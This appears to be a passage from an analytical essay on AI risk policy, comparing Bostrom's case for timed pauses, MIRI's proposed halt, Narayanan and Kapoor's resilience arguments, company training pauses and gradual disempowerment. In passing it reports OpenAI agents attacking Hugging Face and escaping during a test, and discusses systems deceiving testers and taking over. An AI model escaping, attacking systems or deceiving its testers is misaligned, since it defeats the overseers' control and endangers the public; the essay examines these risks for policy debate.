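Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it need not last long if progress is very fast. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting would lower it by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year. At the same rate of progress, someone who started with a 50% risk should stop waiting once it had fallen to about 19%. Anyone who finds this reckless has to reject one of the assumptions, most obviously the exclusion of future people.

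The same formula can support MIRI's conclusion. It implies that someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects it to fall by 3% a year should wait about 25 years. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the misalignment premise, not just about how to value lives.

Several refinements change the length of the waits but not the overall pattern. Risk aversion lengthens them, while giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off shortens them, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A frail 85-year-old may therefore prefer an earlier date than a healthy teenager, even if they agree on every fact in the model.

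Bostrom also distinguishes the years before AGI exists from a pause between its creation and its general use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and he would use test results to decide when to go ahead. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best length for this pause is months or a few years.

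MIRI's proposed halt would come before this stage. If a system can deceive its testers or escape, the period that Bostrom finds most useful is also the most dangerous. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Bostrom's plan therefore needs a secure place to study the system, which AI companies did not reliably have in 2026.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reaction is natural, since the paper recommends speed for the first stage, but Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A pause that worked perfectly in the model could do harm in practice, but a government might reasonably want a pause to protect people not yet born.

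### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience than into restricting who can build AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that openly released models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. Restrictions also concentrate the market. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

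Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience is computer security. For years, attackers have been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, and governments never had to ban the tools. But teenagers were able to take down major websites before defences caught up. Attackers using AI could do similar damage to hospitals and power grids, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for better defences now.

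In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention:

- it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has happened
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance by emergency decree

The more of these marks a rule has, the more justification it needs. The core ban in the British bill has the first mark but not the third, because Parliament would have to pass it. The kill switch amendment would give a minister emergency powers, so it comes closer to having the third.

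The second mark fits misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist uses a company's model to plan an attack, restricting what the company may sell burdens a third party rather than the attacker. But if the company's own system escapes and does damage, the company is about as directly responsible as anyone could be. The second mark therefore counts more against some rules on bioweapons than against rules on misaligned systems.

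The obvious objection to the case for resilience is that resilience can't help if people permanently lose control of AI. Resilience is the ability to recover from a shock, and a successful takeover would leave nobody able to recover. MIRI similarly argues that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI, but not permanent disempowerment by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stronger defences would make it harder for a misaligned system to gain power. They add that a system with bad judgement would fail at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. The first point is reasonable for systems well short of superintelligence. The second is less convincing after the summer of 2026, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June and continued testing.

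Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these measures, but cautiously and ready to change course. Open release makes changing course difficult, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A government can lift a pause, at least in principle, though Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent.

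### What company pauses achieve

AI companies have started to slow down a little on their own. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its own model training. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

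The AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect could be this small because rival companies keep training their models and much research can continue with existing ones.

The pause may still have been worthwhile. Even if a superintelligence would prevent all deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 19,000, to make up for the roughly 425,000 people who would die during a delay of two and a half days. Alignment work by 100 skilled people might well lower the risk that much. Nearly all the benefit would come from this work rather than from the later date. That fits the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk from AI isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build it.

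Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

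Critics who accept most of the superintelligence argument think all this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

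Competition limits what any company can do alone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Bostrom nevertheless finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive, because it needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up.

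Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers, and that companies should use the extra time to put serious controls in place. Anthropic's delay had only a small effect, largely because the other companies didn't stop. This supports Adler's call for pacing across all the leading developers, but it is little evidence of how well a legal pause covering every company would work.

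### Measures that do not need the scenario

AI can do people great harm without being superintelligent. The simplest case is misuse, which limits on the model itself only partly prevent. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish one meant to sell shoes from one meant to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers protect against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, checks on orders for synthetic DNA would hinder even a bioterrorist who had never used AI.

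*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions could stop responding to human needs. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. This scenario doesn't require the premise that AI systems will seek power. Tests for deception would not detect it, because every system might be doing exactly what its owner wants.

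The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this distinction in their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They doubt that accumulating harms would end in extinction, but they think inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press are serious enough to act on anyway.

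The table lists several measures, with a reason for each that does not depend on superintelligence and the measure's probable effect if the scenario is true.

| Measure | Reason without the scenario | Effect if the scenario is true |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Regulators learn about accidents and misuse | Earlier warning |
| Better security for model weights | Criminals and hostile states steal models | Harder for others to copy a dangerous system |
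| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Attackers already target them | Fewer easy routes to power, though perhaps not enough |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Bioterrorism | One dangerous route becomes harder |
| Support for a free press and people who lose their jobs | Political and economic damage | Some help against gradual disempowerment, little against a fast takeover |
| Open release of models | Competition, and better tools for defenders | Control may become harder |

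Governments could adopt the first five measures without deciding who is right about superintelligence. The measures would impose some burdens, and a badly designed reporting rule could waste a lot of safety engineers' time, but most of them would delay AI little. The effect of open release, however, could be good or very bad depending on whether the scenario is true. A government that is unsure could consider open release model by model, starting with those that add least to what attackers can already do.
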